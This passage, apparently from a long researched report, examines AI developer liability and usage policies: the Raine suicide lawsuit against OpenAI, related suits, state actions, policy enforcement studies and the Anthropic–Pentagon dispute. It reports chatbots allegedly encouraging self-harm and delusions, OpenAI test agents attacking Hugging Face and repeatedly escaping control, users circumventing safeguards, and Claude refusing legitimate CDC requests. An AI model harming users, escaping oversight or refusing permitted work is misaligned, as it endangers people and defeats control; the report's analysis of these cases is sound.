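2. The dangers of the design outweigh its benefits. Once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the maker must prove that the benefits are greater.

The Raine family argues both that no ordinary consumer would expect a chatbot to befriend a child and then help him harm himself, and that OpenAI could have built a safer version at little cost.

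Misuse can still be a complete defence, but only if it was so extraordinary that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it. If the misuse was foreseeable, the user's carelessness may reduce the damages without removing the maker's liability. The word "unforeseeable" in OpenAI's filing therefore matters more than "misuse". The EU's AI Act also uses the concept of reasonably foreseeable misuse, with its own definition.

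The plaintiffs must also persuade the courts that a chatbot is a product, because strict liability, which doesn't require proof of carelessness, applies to products and generally not to services or ideas. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) describes the suits as an attempt to apply familiar doctrines to a new kind of harm, caused by conversations with language models. One early ruling supports the plaintiffs. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to sue Character.AI, a maker of companion chatbots, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech* (2025) explains that the judge treated the chatbot as a product. The ruling decided only whether the case could continue, and it does not bind California's courts. The companies in that case agreed to settle in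 January 2026.

If the California courts disagree, the Raine family can still argue negligence, which would require showing that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care. Foreseeability matters in negligence too, since nobody can guard against a danger they had no reason to expect.

### Whether a ban in the terms shifts responsibility

OpenAI's reliance on its terms is hard to reconcile with its claim that the use was unforeseeable, because a company rarely forbids something it hasn't thought of. The developers in the model-card study seldom warned about what people would do with their models, but OpenAI had named self-harm in its usage policies, told its model how to respond to people in distress and tested answers about suicide. A jury could easily conclude that OpenAI expected some users to bring up suicide.

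OpenAI could respond by describing the use more narrowly, conceding that distressed teenagers would predictably talk to ChatGPT but denying that it could have foreseen one of them repeatedly getting around its safeguards. Almost any event looks unforeseeable if described in enough detail. But courts generally ask whether a maker could have foreseen the kind of harm, not the exact sequence of events, which favours the parents.

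What OpenAI knew before April 2025 is less clear. When the company wrote in August 2025 that its safeguards weaken in long conversations, it said it had learned this "over time". The parents' complaint leaves open whether OpenAI discovered the problem before releasing GPT-4o or in the months afterwards. In September 2025 Altman estimated that, of the people who die by suicide each week, about 1,500 had probably talked about it with ChatGPT. His estimate makes it much harder for OpenAI to call such conversations unforeseeable in cases about later deaths, though it is not evidence that ChatGPT caused any of the deaths it covers. Adam died five months before Altman gave that estimate, so internal test results and emails from before April 2025 would be better evidence in his case than anything OpenAI has published since.

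Suppose a maker does know that people ignore its ban. If 1,000 people are inclined to use a product dangerously and 900 obey the ban, the ban protects those 900 but not the other 100. The ban is useful but may still be inadequate, so the maker should ask whether it could reasonably protect the rest in some other way, such as a safer design.

The parents say that OpenAI had other precautions available. By their account, its monitoring software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, yet nothing ended the conversations or alerted anyone. They add that ChatGPT refused outright when asked for copyrighted books. Software that scans the messages of hundreds of millions of people will raise many false alarms, such as when someone is writing fiction or seeking help for a friend. But 377 flags on one account are much stronger evidence of danger than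 a single flag.

OpenAI's argument also has some merit. A chatbot that refused to discuss suicide might turn away people who have nobody else to talk to at that moment. Chatbots also can't verify what users say about themselves or why they are asking. Someone who reads a clear rule and deliberately gets around the safeguards bears some responsibility for what follows, at least if they are a healthy adult. And if courts gave bans no weight, companies would have less reason to state them plainly.

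A chatbot has options between refusing to talk and carrying on. In a September 2025 open letter that the parents cite, a group of clinicians recommended that ChatGPT respond to any mention of suicidal thoughts by telling the user that it is not human and directing them to a trusted person or a crisis line. OpenAI says ChatGPT directed Adam to help many times, so a jury would have to consider whether repeating such messages was enough once he continued the conversation.

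Whether a ban should make users responsible for breaking it depends largely on who they are. A software firm that buys access to a model can take on the responsibility its contract assigns, because it can read the terms, take legal advice, train its staff and buy insurance. A 16-year-old in a mental health crisis can't, and California law lets minors cancel most of their contracts anyway. He is also the person the ban should protect, so making him responsible for breaking it defeats its purpose. OpenAI wrote the ban, could see breaches of it and could stop a conversation, so a sentence in its terms of use seems a poor reason to move responsibility to the user.

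### The litigation since

The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026), issued on 3 February, joined 12 cases against OpenAI, including the Raines', into one coordinated proceeding in San Francisco. OpenAI supported this and Adam's father opposed it. The order paused the cases until a trial judge took over. In August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved the plaintiffs' team of lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). By 1 December the proceeding had grown to 33 lawsuits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Coordination makes consistent rulings more likely on shared questions, including whether ChatGPT is a product, but whether a particular person's use was foreseeable will still depend partly on the facts of each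 case.

Some of the people harmed took no part in the ChatGPT conversations at issue, so OpenAI can't say that they broke its terms. Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. His estate alleges that ChatGPT validated his belief that she was spying on him. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that federal judge Richard Seeborg refused to halt the estate's case while the state cases proceed. He reasoned that whether the model encourages harm to other people is not necessarily the same question as whether it encourages self-harm. His ruling did not decide whether OpenAI is liable.

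A victim's widow has sued OpenAI over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss her claim. The company argues that it could not have known what the gunman was planning and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The widow has replied that the constitutional right to free speech does not protect OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

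OpenAI would find it harder to plead ignorance if someone had warned it about a particular user. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* describes a suit by a woman who says she reported a user's abuse to the company. She alleges that OpenAI called her report "extremely serious and troubling" but did not restrict his account. If she proves this, she will have shown that OpenAI knew about this user, so she will not need to rely on what it could have predicted about users in general.

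Lawsuits against social media companies give some idea of how juries might respond. Bloomberg Law's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026) reports that verdicts in New Mexico and California state courts in March 2026 held prominent platforms liable for harm to minors. The comparison is imperfect because a social network mostly passes on what other people have written, while ChatGPT generates its own answers. That makes it harder for OpenAI to blame someone else for the content.

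State governments have since joined private plaintiffs in suing OpenAI. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued the company in their own state's courts. Florida had done so in June. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the eight suits share lawyers and long passages of text. The states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims, especially to parents, while ChatGPT assisted with violence and suicide, gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged delusions. They also accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent.

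OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and break reminders, and that no system can be perfect. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), the company had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August. These measures may prevent future harm, but most of them came after the deaths at issue in the earliest lawsuits.

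OpenAI's terms of use help it less against the states' deception claims than in a product liability case, where it can cite a ban as evidence that the user did something wrong. In a deception case, the court compares what the company told the public with what it knew, and a ban in the small print does little to correct a misleading promise of safety. The states also point to the app's age rating, which OpenAI set at 12 or 13 and above. A company that presents a product as suitable for teenagers will struggle to argue that it did not expect them to use it, with or without their parents' consent.

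### An attack by models that nobody else could use

California's own lawsuit concerns models that OpenAI had not released. The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) announced the suit in November, after OpenAI's experimental AI agents attacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing website, in July. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous, removed safeguards that it builds into its public models, and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it days later, and that the company has since admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. To show that OpenAI understood the danger,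 the state cites nearly a decade of the company's own warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks. Because no customer was deploying the models and no user had breached OpenAI's terms, only OpenAI could have judged whether the tests were safe to run, unless it had let an outside auditor examine its plans first.

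## Developers' usage policies and whether anyone follows them

OpenAI's usage policy, which lists forbidden and restricted uses, bans using ChatGPT for self-harm, and the company has cited this ban in court. Most large developers have such a policy. Unlike the advice in a model card, a usage policy turns the developer's judgement into rules, with penalties for breaking them.

### How a judgement becomes a rule

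In *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), an early survey of 30 developers, Klyman found that developers write these policies without input from users or outside partners. A developer that runs a model on its own servers usually makes the policy part of its terms of service. For example, Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) are a contract that includes the usage policy, and people accept the contract by using the service. A developer that lets people download a model can put the restrictions in the model's copyright licence.

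Enforcement can start before release. OpenAI removed some erotic material from GPT-4's training data and trained the model to refuse requests for illicit advice. Once a model is in use, separate software can screen what people type and what the model writes, and the developer can act against accounts. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* allows the company to warn customers, limit their access or end it. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, a help page on enforcement, describes automated detection combined with human review. Google notifies people who break the rules and may restrict the accounts of repeat offenders, who can appeal.

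The changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) records that businesses building on its models once had to submit their applications for review in advance. In October 2022 OpenAI stopped making them wait for approval, and in November it stopped requiring them to register and relied on monitoring instead. Reviewing applications would be slow with today's number of customers, but OpenAI could learn from it what a deployer planned to do, whereas monitoring shows only what the deployer sends to the model and what comes back.

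### Four policies on hiring

All four policies below have a clause that covers hiring. Anthropic's policy took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API usage policy*, and OpenAI's on 20 November. The other two are Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) and the *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) of SpaceXSI, formerly xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot.

| Developer | What the clause covers | Human involvement required | Duty to tell applicants about the AI |
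|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Screening, ranking, advancing or rejecting candidates | A qualified person with authority to change the result must meaningfully review it before anyone acts on it | Yes |
| OpenAI | Automated high-stakes actions that materially affect a person's interests | "Human review" | None in this clause |
| Google | Automated decisions that materially harm a person's rights | "Human supervision" | None in this clause |
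| SpaceXSI | High-stakes automated decisions that affect a person's rights or well-being | None mentioned | Only a general rule on being open about using AI |

Anthropic's policy clearly covers an employer whose software ranks 400 applicants for a recruiter, who then phones the top 20. The policy requires the employer to tell applicants that it used AI and to have a qualified person review the ranking. If the recruiter never looks at the other 380 applications, it is hard to call the review meaningful.

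The employer has more room to argue that it complies with the other three policies. It could tell OpenAI that the recruiter's choice of whom to phone counts as human review. It could tell Google that nobody has a right to an interview. SpaceXSI's clause makes no exception for human review, but the employer could say that a ranking is not a decision. That clause also appears in a list of ways to break the law, so SpaceXSI may have meant to ban only unlawful decisions. The same product might therefore breach one developer's policy and comply with another's.

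Even Anthropic's more precise rule is difficult to enforce. A developer can train a model to refuse to rank people, but can't train it to detect whether a recruiter will check the ranking, because the résumés and the ranking look the same either way. The employer knows what its recruiter does, and an auditor could find out by visiting the office or examining its records.

Anthropic and OpenAI set similar but not identical conditions for uses in medicine and law. Anthropic's policy waives human review for certain decisions that wholly favour the person, such as approving insurance cover for care that a clinician has ordered. Hiring decisions are not among them, so an employer may not let the model advance even the strongest candidates without human review. OpenAI has a separate rule for professional advice. According to *OpenAI updates usage policies*, which the law firm Baker Donelson wrote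 for its clients, the October 2025 policy banned tailored advice that requires a licence unless a licensed professional was appropriately involved. The current version bans building or offering AI tools that give other people such advice. A tenant who asks ChatGPT about her own eviction now has less reason to worry about breaking the rules, but a company selling a legal chatbot still needs to involve a lawyer.

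Anthropic has changed its rules too. Its August 2025 *Usage policy update* limited the high-risk requirements to cases where consumers see the model's output, and excluded dealings between businesses. An employer that used its rankings of applicants only internally could have concluded that it was exempt. The current policy has no such limit, so the employer may now have a duty to inform applicants even if its software is unchanged.

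### What the policies share

Klyman's survey of 30 policies, as they stood in April 2024, found 127 distinct bans. All 30 policies prohibited illegal content, but their other bans varied widely. Misinformation and harassment each appeared in 26 policies, and harm to children in 21. Only eight restricted medical advice, and seven mentioned weapons. Anthropic's policy contained 69 of the 127 bans and OpenAI's 46, while the Technology Innovation Institute, a developer in the United Arab Emirates, had six. A short policy can still be strict, because a general ban on breaking the law covers a great deal.

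Many of the bans protect the developer's business. Twenty-two policies restricted using a model to train other models or build a competing service, while twenty-one explicitly mentioned harm to children. The ban on illegal content already covered child abuse material, so these counts don't show that developers cared more about competitors. But Klyman argues that developers choose their bans largely to reduce their own legal, political and reputational risks.

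Differences between developers' policies also make enforcement harder for companies that distribute models from several developers. Amazon's cloud service offered models from Anthropic and at least five other developers. Anthropic's policy matched each of the others on fewer than 60% of the 127 items, so Amazon would have needed to enforce several different sets of rules. Klyman found little evidence that distributors were using the available tools to enforce developers' policies.

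A later comparison found more agreement on high-stakes decisions. Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, examined the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI in November 2025. Every company except DeepSeek had rules for high-stakes uses, and their lists were similar. Developers therefore seem to agree more on which decisions are risky than on what a deployer must do about them. Of 15 broad categories, only four appeared in all five companies' terms: illegal activity, violence, child safety and abuse of the developer's own platform.

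Anthropic's terms covered all 15 categories, partly because the researchers drew the categories from Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies. They recorded no privacy rule for Google, although its policy forbids violating other people's privacy. Their comparison is a better guide to how detailed each company's policy is than to what it permits.

Davidson and colleagues also found companies promoting uses that their own terms caution against. OpenAI's service terms stated that its products were not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition. In January 2026 the company launched ChatGPT Health and said that more than 230 million people a week asked ChatGPT about health and wellness. Answering general questions is different from diagnosis, so the product need not contradict the terms. But many of those people presumably want to know what is wrong with them, and the company has a commercial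 reason to encourage their questions.

### What developers reveal about enforcement

Klyman found little public information about how developers enforced their policies. Of 14 developers that supplied transparency reports in 2024, ten gave general details of enforcement, eight disclosed whether users could appeal, and seven disclosed whether they explained their decisions. Google reported that it had taken no enforcement action under its generative AI policy.

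*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 kinds of information they might disclose. A company could earn one point for describing how it enforces its usage policy and another for publishing enforcement statistics, even if it didn't enforce the policy well. The average total score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. The researchers had added 55 items and made others stricter, which may account for much of the fall, but some companies had also stopped disclosing information they used to publish.

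Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* (2025) reported 690,000 banned accounts and 35,000 appeals in the first half of 2025. For the second half, *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately* cites newer company figures of 1.45 million bans, 52,000 appeals and 1,700 successful appeals. Anthropic does enforce its rules, but the totals don't show how many bans were for fraud, for using Claude from an unsupported country or for ranking job applicants without review, and they can't show how many violations went unnoticed. The low number of successful appeals could mean that Anthropic seldom makes mistakes or that it seldom admits them. An outsider would need to examine a sample of cases to tell which.

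A developer can also fail to enforce a ban when it has the means to do so. Around the start of 2026, people used xAI's Grok to make sexualised images of women and children on X. Bloomberg Law's *Grok Makes Sexual Images of Kids as Users Test AI Guardrails* (2026) noted that the images of minors appeared to violate xAI's policy. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of at least 20,000 images since 25 December. In mid-January, after widespread criticism, xAI disabled the creation of sexualised images of real people, according to Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). The company ran both the model and the network where the images appeared, so it could have seen the violations and stopped them sooner.

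### Broken terms in open-source projects

Arshid, Bifolco and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning in the Wild*, looked for violations in publicly available code. They chose 16 keywords, such as healthcare and autonomous driving, based on the uses the EU's AI Act treats as high-risk. They found 12,523 projects on GitHub, a code-sharing website, that were listed under matching topics and written mainly in Python. They kept the 173 that relied on a popular Hugging Face library for running AI models, then read the code to see what each project did with a model's output. In 45 projects, the output drove a decision or recommendation.

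Of those 45 projects, 36 had no step at which a person had to approve the result. One of the 36 sent a car's sensor data to a model and turned its answer directly into throttle and brake commands. One of the other nine, a medical project, paused until a health professional confirmed or rejected the model's diagnosis.

The researchers then compared each project with the terms of the models it used and judged that 25 of the 45 projects (56%) broke the terms of at least one model. Fourteen of the 25 used OpenAI's GPT models, whose policy at the time forbade automating high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas without human review.

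The researchers deliberately selected risky fields and kept only projects in which a model drove decisions. They were looking where violations were most likely, so the 56% does not estimate how often software in general breaks the rules. The 25 projects make up 14% of the 173, and nobody checked the other 12,350 for violations. Some of the projects may be exercises or prototypes that nobody has used on a real patient or road. The study left out commercial software, which could be better or worse. It also provides no evidence about hiring, because only one project on automated hiring used the library and it was not among the final 45.

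Some of the 25 may not have broken a rule. A clinic could have a doctor check the results outside the software, which the code would not show. The researchers also counted projects that went against a line in Google's Gemini terms telling people not to rely on the service for medical, legal or financial advice. That line is closer to a warning than a ban, so ignoring it may be unwise without breaching the terms.

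Forty of the 45 projects processed the model's output before using it, for example by blocking prescriptions for drugs that are dangerous together. These checks could prevent serious mistakes, but they don't satisfy a policy that requires human review. The study shows that people publish software that appears to ignore usage policies, even when the model's developer could read the code.

### Models that anyone can download

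Arshid and colleagues describe the apparent violations as involving only proprietary models, but their list includes versions of Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen. These are open-weight models. The developer publishes the weights, which are the numbers the model learned in training, and anyone can download them and run the model on their own computer. The developer can forbid a use, but it can't see what people type, suspend their accounts or take back the copies. People can also fine-tune the model until it stops refusing.

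Open-weight developers have to rely on the licence to restrict how people use a model. Permissive licences such as Apache 2.0 and MIT, written for ordinary software, allow almost any use. Meta's Llama licence and the Responsible AI Licences, which several research groups have adopted, list banned uses. In Klyman's survey, open-weight developers had slightly longer lists than other developers, with an average of 24.5 bans compared with 20. One possible reason is that developers have little to lose by adding bans they can't enforce. Open-weight developers also tend to copy standard licences with long lists.

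A court might not uphold these bans. The licences rest on copyright, but copyright generally requires a human author, and no court has settled whether it protects a model's weights. A developer could argue instead that the usage policy is a contract, but it would have to show that the user knew of the terms and agreed to them, and American courts are often sceptical of terms that a website merely links to. Klyman also cites an argument that developers can't sue people who receive a model from someone else, even if the licence is valid. Companies may still obey the bans to avoid legal risk, but someone planning a fraud probably won't.

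*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Nearly all had a model card and 75% had some safety information, but only 21% referred to a usage policy. About 61% had permissive licences. More popular models did not have more thorough documentation.

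Alibaba's Qwen models made up 19% of the sample. Alibaba's usage policy forbids automated decisions affecting people's rights, but the company releases most Qwen models under Apache 2.0, which contains no such restriction. The model cards don't mention the policy either, so a programmer could read everything that came with a model and never learn of the ban. Arshid and colleagues counted four projects as breaking Qwen's terms, but some of those programmers may not have been bound by the policy.

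Chae and colleagues want developers to provide a safety card, which describes a model's origins and safety test results, together with a standard usage policy and a licence that makes the policy binding. This would help most with deployers who want to follow the rules, because they could find out what the rules are. It would also give developers a clearer legal claim over violations, but they would still have to learn of those violations from someone else, such as a journalist, an auditor or one of the deployer's own employees.

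### Should developers write the rules?

Developers can change their usage policies faster than most legislatures can pass laws. OpenAI's changelog has 14 entries since February 2021, and the latest changes took effect 30 days after the company announced them. A developer also knows which dangerous tasks its model can do, and its policy applies to every customer at once, including those that never considered the risk.

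These advantages matter most when a request is dangerous in itself. If someone asks for working malware, a developer that runs the model on its own servers can see the request, train the model to refuse such requests and suspend the account. Still, the developer sometimes needs to know who is asking, so Anthropic lets security researchers and life scientists apply for looser safeguards.

A rule for everyone can also forbid harmless or useful work. Meta's policy for Llama 2 banned uses related to operating heavy machinery that could injure someone, but didn't define heavy machinery. Klyman points out that a company using the model to turn spoken instructions into robot commands could plausibly be in violation. Bans on drug-related content can likewise hinder organisations that help people who use drugs stay safe. The deployer is better placed to judge such cases, but it has more reason to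 decide in its own favour.

Klyman objects more broadly that nobody chose these companies to make rules for society. A customer who dislikes a developer's policy can try another developer, but a job applicant ranked by an employer's software has no such choice. She may not know which model ranked her, she has no say in its policy, and she is unlikely to find out if the employer skips the human review. The usage policy is an agreement between two other parties, but a law could give her a right to complain and an authority to hear the complaint.

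Large customers are in a stronger position because they can negotiate exceptions. OpenAI may exempt particular partners from some of its restrictions, and Anthropic may tailor its restrictions for certain government customers if it judges the remaining safeguards adequate. These exceptions can be sensible, since a government agency may have lawful duties that a private company lacks. But they weaken the claim that the same rules apply to everyone, and the public often can't see the terms. Negotiations can also fail, as when Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over two banned uses.

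## Anthropic and the Pentagon: a dispute over two banned uses

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024, and in 2025 the Pentagon got a dedicated version called Claude Gov. The usage policy for the Pentagon's work was looser than the one for ordinary customers and allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But it always banned using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or for mass surveillance of Americans. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out this history, most of which neither side disputes.

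Anthropic decided which uses to forbid but had no technical means of enforcing either ban, so it relied on the Pentagon to comply. It could not see what the Pentagon typed into Claude. Claude Gov recorded a risk score for each request, but Anthropic had no access to the scores, and the scoring software could not block anything.

This suited both sides for a while. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the two signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

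### "Any lawful use"

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing a new platform, GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Under such a clause, the law is the only limit. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. For three months its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Pentagon's under secretary responsible for research, Emil Michael, exchanged emails and draft contract language.

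On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War (the Trump administration's title for the defence secretary), ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services. After that, exempting Anthropic would have meant departing from a general policy.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, but wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted.

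The government responded with three measures:

1. On the afternoon of 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. The Pentagon and some other agencies had six months to phase it out.
2. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic, including business unrelated to defence.
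3. On 3 March, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws, which let the Pentagon keep a supplier's products out of sensitive systems.

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff that later leaked. He was describing a rival, so his memo alone is weak evidence of what OpenAI conceded. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case history, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, lists a brief supporting Anthropic that employees of OpenAI and Google filed in their personal capacities.

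The Pentagon did not immediately stop using Claude. The Internet Governance Project, a group that studies internet policy, writes that the military used it in an attack on Iran on 28 February, less than 24 hours after Trump's order. If so, the Pentagon still trusted Claude enough to use it in combat and depended on it enough to have reason to worry about losing it.

### Unreliable, or wrong

Anthropic argued both that Claude would do the job badly and that nobody should use AI for it at all. Amodei tended to give these two kinds of reasons together, but they need different evidence.

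On weapons, Amodei argued mainly that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. In an email of 15 January, he said the proposed limits came from knowing the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", not from second-guessing how the Pentagon conducts operations.

He used both arguments about surveillance. One was that Claude might fail by collecting more information about Americans than its user intended. Anthropic also held that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, an objection that applies even if Claude makes no mistakes. In a January essay, Amodei had called for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI within democracies, and the company said that dropping its limits would contradict its "deeply held values".

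Imagining a much better model helps separate the two kinds of reason. If a future Claude identified military targets more accurately than trained soldiers do, the reliability argument against autonomous weapons would be much weaker, and Anthropic would have to lift the ban or defend it on other grounds. But a better model would make mass surveillance more worrying. The Internet Governance Project points out that American agencies can lawfully buy location data, browsing histories and financial records from commercial brokers. Until recently there was too much of this data for anyone to analyse at scale, which gave people some protection, but a model that worked perfectly would remove that protection.

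Anthropic is well placed to judge how reliable its model is, but less so than it might seem. It trained Claude and has seen it fail in many settings. Its claim is also more believable because it was arguing against its own sales, although a reputation for caution has commercial value too. But before the military uses a new Claude model, the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test it with prompts that imitate real tasks and compare the results with human answers. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests. A weapon would also combine the model with sensors, communication links and rules about targets. The hiring models described earlier looked fair until researchers added realistic details about the employer. Similarly, a model that seems safe or unsafe in Anthropic's laboratory could behave differently inside a weapon.

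So Anthropic and the Pentagon each held part of the evidence about reliability. The court's order includes Anthropic's conclusion but no error rates. An auditor with a security clearance could have examined Anthropic's results alongside the Pentagon's and reported how often Claude misidentified a target, under what conditions, and how its error rate compared with a human crew's.

Here, as with hiring, test results can't settle how many wrongful deaths are acceptable, or whether a machine should be allowed to cause them. Anthropic's engineers can explain what surveillance AI makes possible, which legislators and voters need to know, but the engineers have no special authority to decide how much the government should know about its citizens.

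But Anthropic did not need that authority to refuse. A company can ordinarily decline to sell its product for a purpose it considers wrong. Anthropic's refusal applies only to Claude, and the Pentagon could go to another developer. If every capable developer imposed the same ban, though, a few private companies would have made the decision for the country.

### The government's case

The government objected above all to a private company limiting what the military may do. Voters can remove a president who abuses military power, but not Amodei. AFPI, a think tank, says it filed the only outside brief supporting the government in one of the two court cases. It accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but argues that a company may not become part of military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

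This argument does not depend on whether Anthropic's two bans are wise. Another developer might forbid the military to use its model to defend a particular ally, or to enforce sanctions the developer's owners dislike. Anyone who wants developers' values to bind the military has to consider developers whose values they don't share.

The government also argued that the law already limits what the military may do. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either banned purpose. If so, the bans should have restricted it little, but it had a practical reason to resist them because their wording was open to dispute. The Internet Governance Project calls the phrase "fully autonomous weapons" imprecise, because the military defines autonomy as working with little or no supervision,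 and no existing weapon decides to kill without any human involvement. If a drone lost contact with its operator and completed an attack the operator had ordered, the contract would not make clear whether that was autonomous warfare, and the commander would need to know immediately.

As an example of how this might work in practice, Michael said that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the bans. Anthropic may have meant the offer as a concession, but a commander under attack would hardly have time to call a software company for permission. The California court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other say over operations.

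But a promise to use Claude lawfully is a weak limit where the law has gaps. Anthropic asked for a clause against the bulk collection of Americans' publicly available information, according to the Internet Governance Project, and the Pentagon refused. Agencies can legally buy and analyse such data, so the promise would not prevent the collection Anthropic wanted to ban.

The government's remaining worry was that Anthropic might withhold a function when soldiers needed it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) traces much of this worry to an Anthropic executive questioning a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Media reports in the court record identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Michael wrote that the executive's questioning raised doubts about whether Anthropic would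 make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to that use.

Michael's original memo warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. That claim failed in the litigation. Anthropic submitted unrebutted evidence that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the military has installed it. The model doesn't change on its own, and Anthropic can only offer a replacement, which the Pentagon tests before accepting.

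The government then relied on a narrower worry that Anthropic might build a hidden restriction into a future version. It had a real, if minor, example of a developer's restrictions blocking legitimate work. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial Claude, which refused some of its requests. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and the record contains no evidence of malice. But restrictions that make sense for the general public had blocked a user with good reason to ask, and a military user could have the same problem at a more critical moment.

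The Pentagon could reasonably prefer a supplier that accepts its terms for this reason, but it doesn't justify singling out Anthropic as a danger, because any developer could hide a flaw in a new model. The government conceded that Claude is no riskier in itself than any other AI model whose workings are opaque, but said Anthropic was different because it could no longer be trusted.

### Why two courts reached different results

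Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March because the 2018 law behind one of the designations requires challenges to go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. The other case went to Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco, who provisionally blocked the government's measures on 26 March and ruled on 27 August. The D.C. Circuit ruled on 25 September.

| | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
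|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | Section 3252, first enacted as part of the 2011 National Defense Authorization Act | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who poses the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function, or otherwise subvert a system | Sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate a system |
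| Designation | Unlawful | Lawful, by 2 votes to 1 |
| Free speech | The government punished Anthropic for its public criticism | The government acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |

Judge Lin read Section 3252 as a law against covert attacks. She held that a supplier that openly insists on contract terms, even stubbornly, is not an adversary trying to subvert a system. She also found that Hegseth had skipped required steps. The Pentagon's rules call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time. Anthropic also had not received notice of the accusations or a chance to answer them before the government acted.

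She concluded that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. Hegseth had accused the company of "a master class in arrogance" in his announcement. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract, writing "we are very close here". He would be unlikely to write that if he believed Anthropic might sabotage the military. Later in the spring, officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a newer model, for defensive cybersecurity.

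The judge's order blocked the designation, Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's boycott. The Pentagon could still stop buying Claude and end its contracts by lawful means. She rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers.

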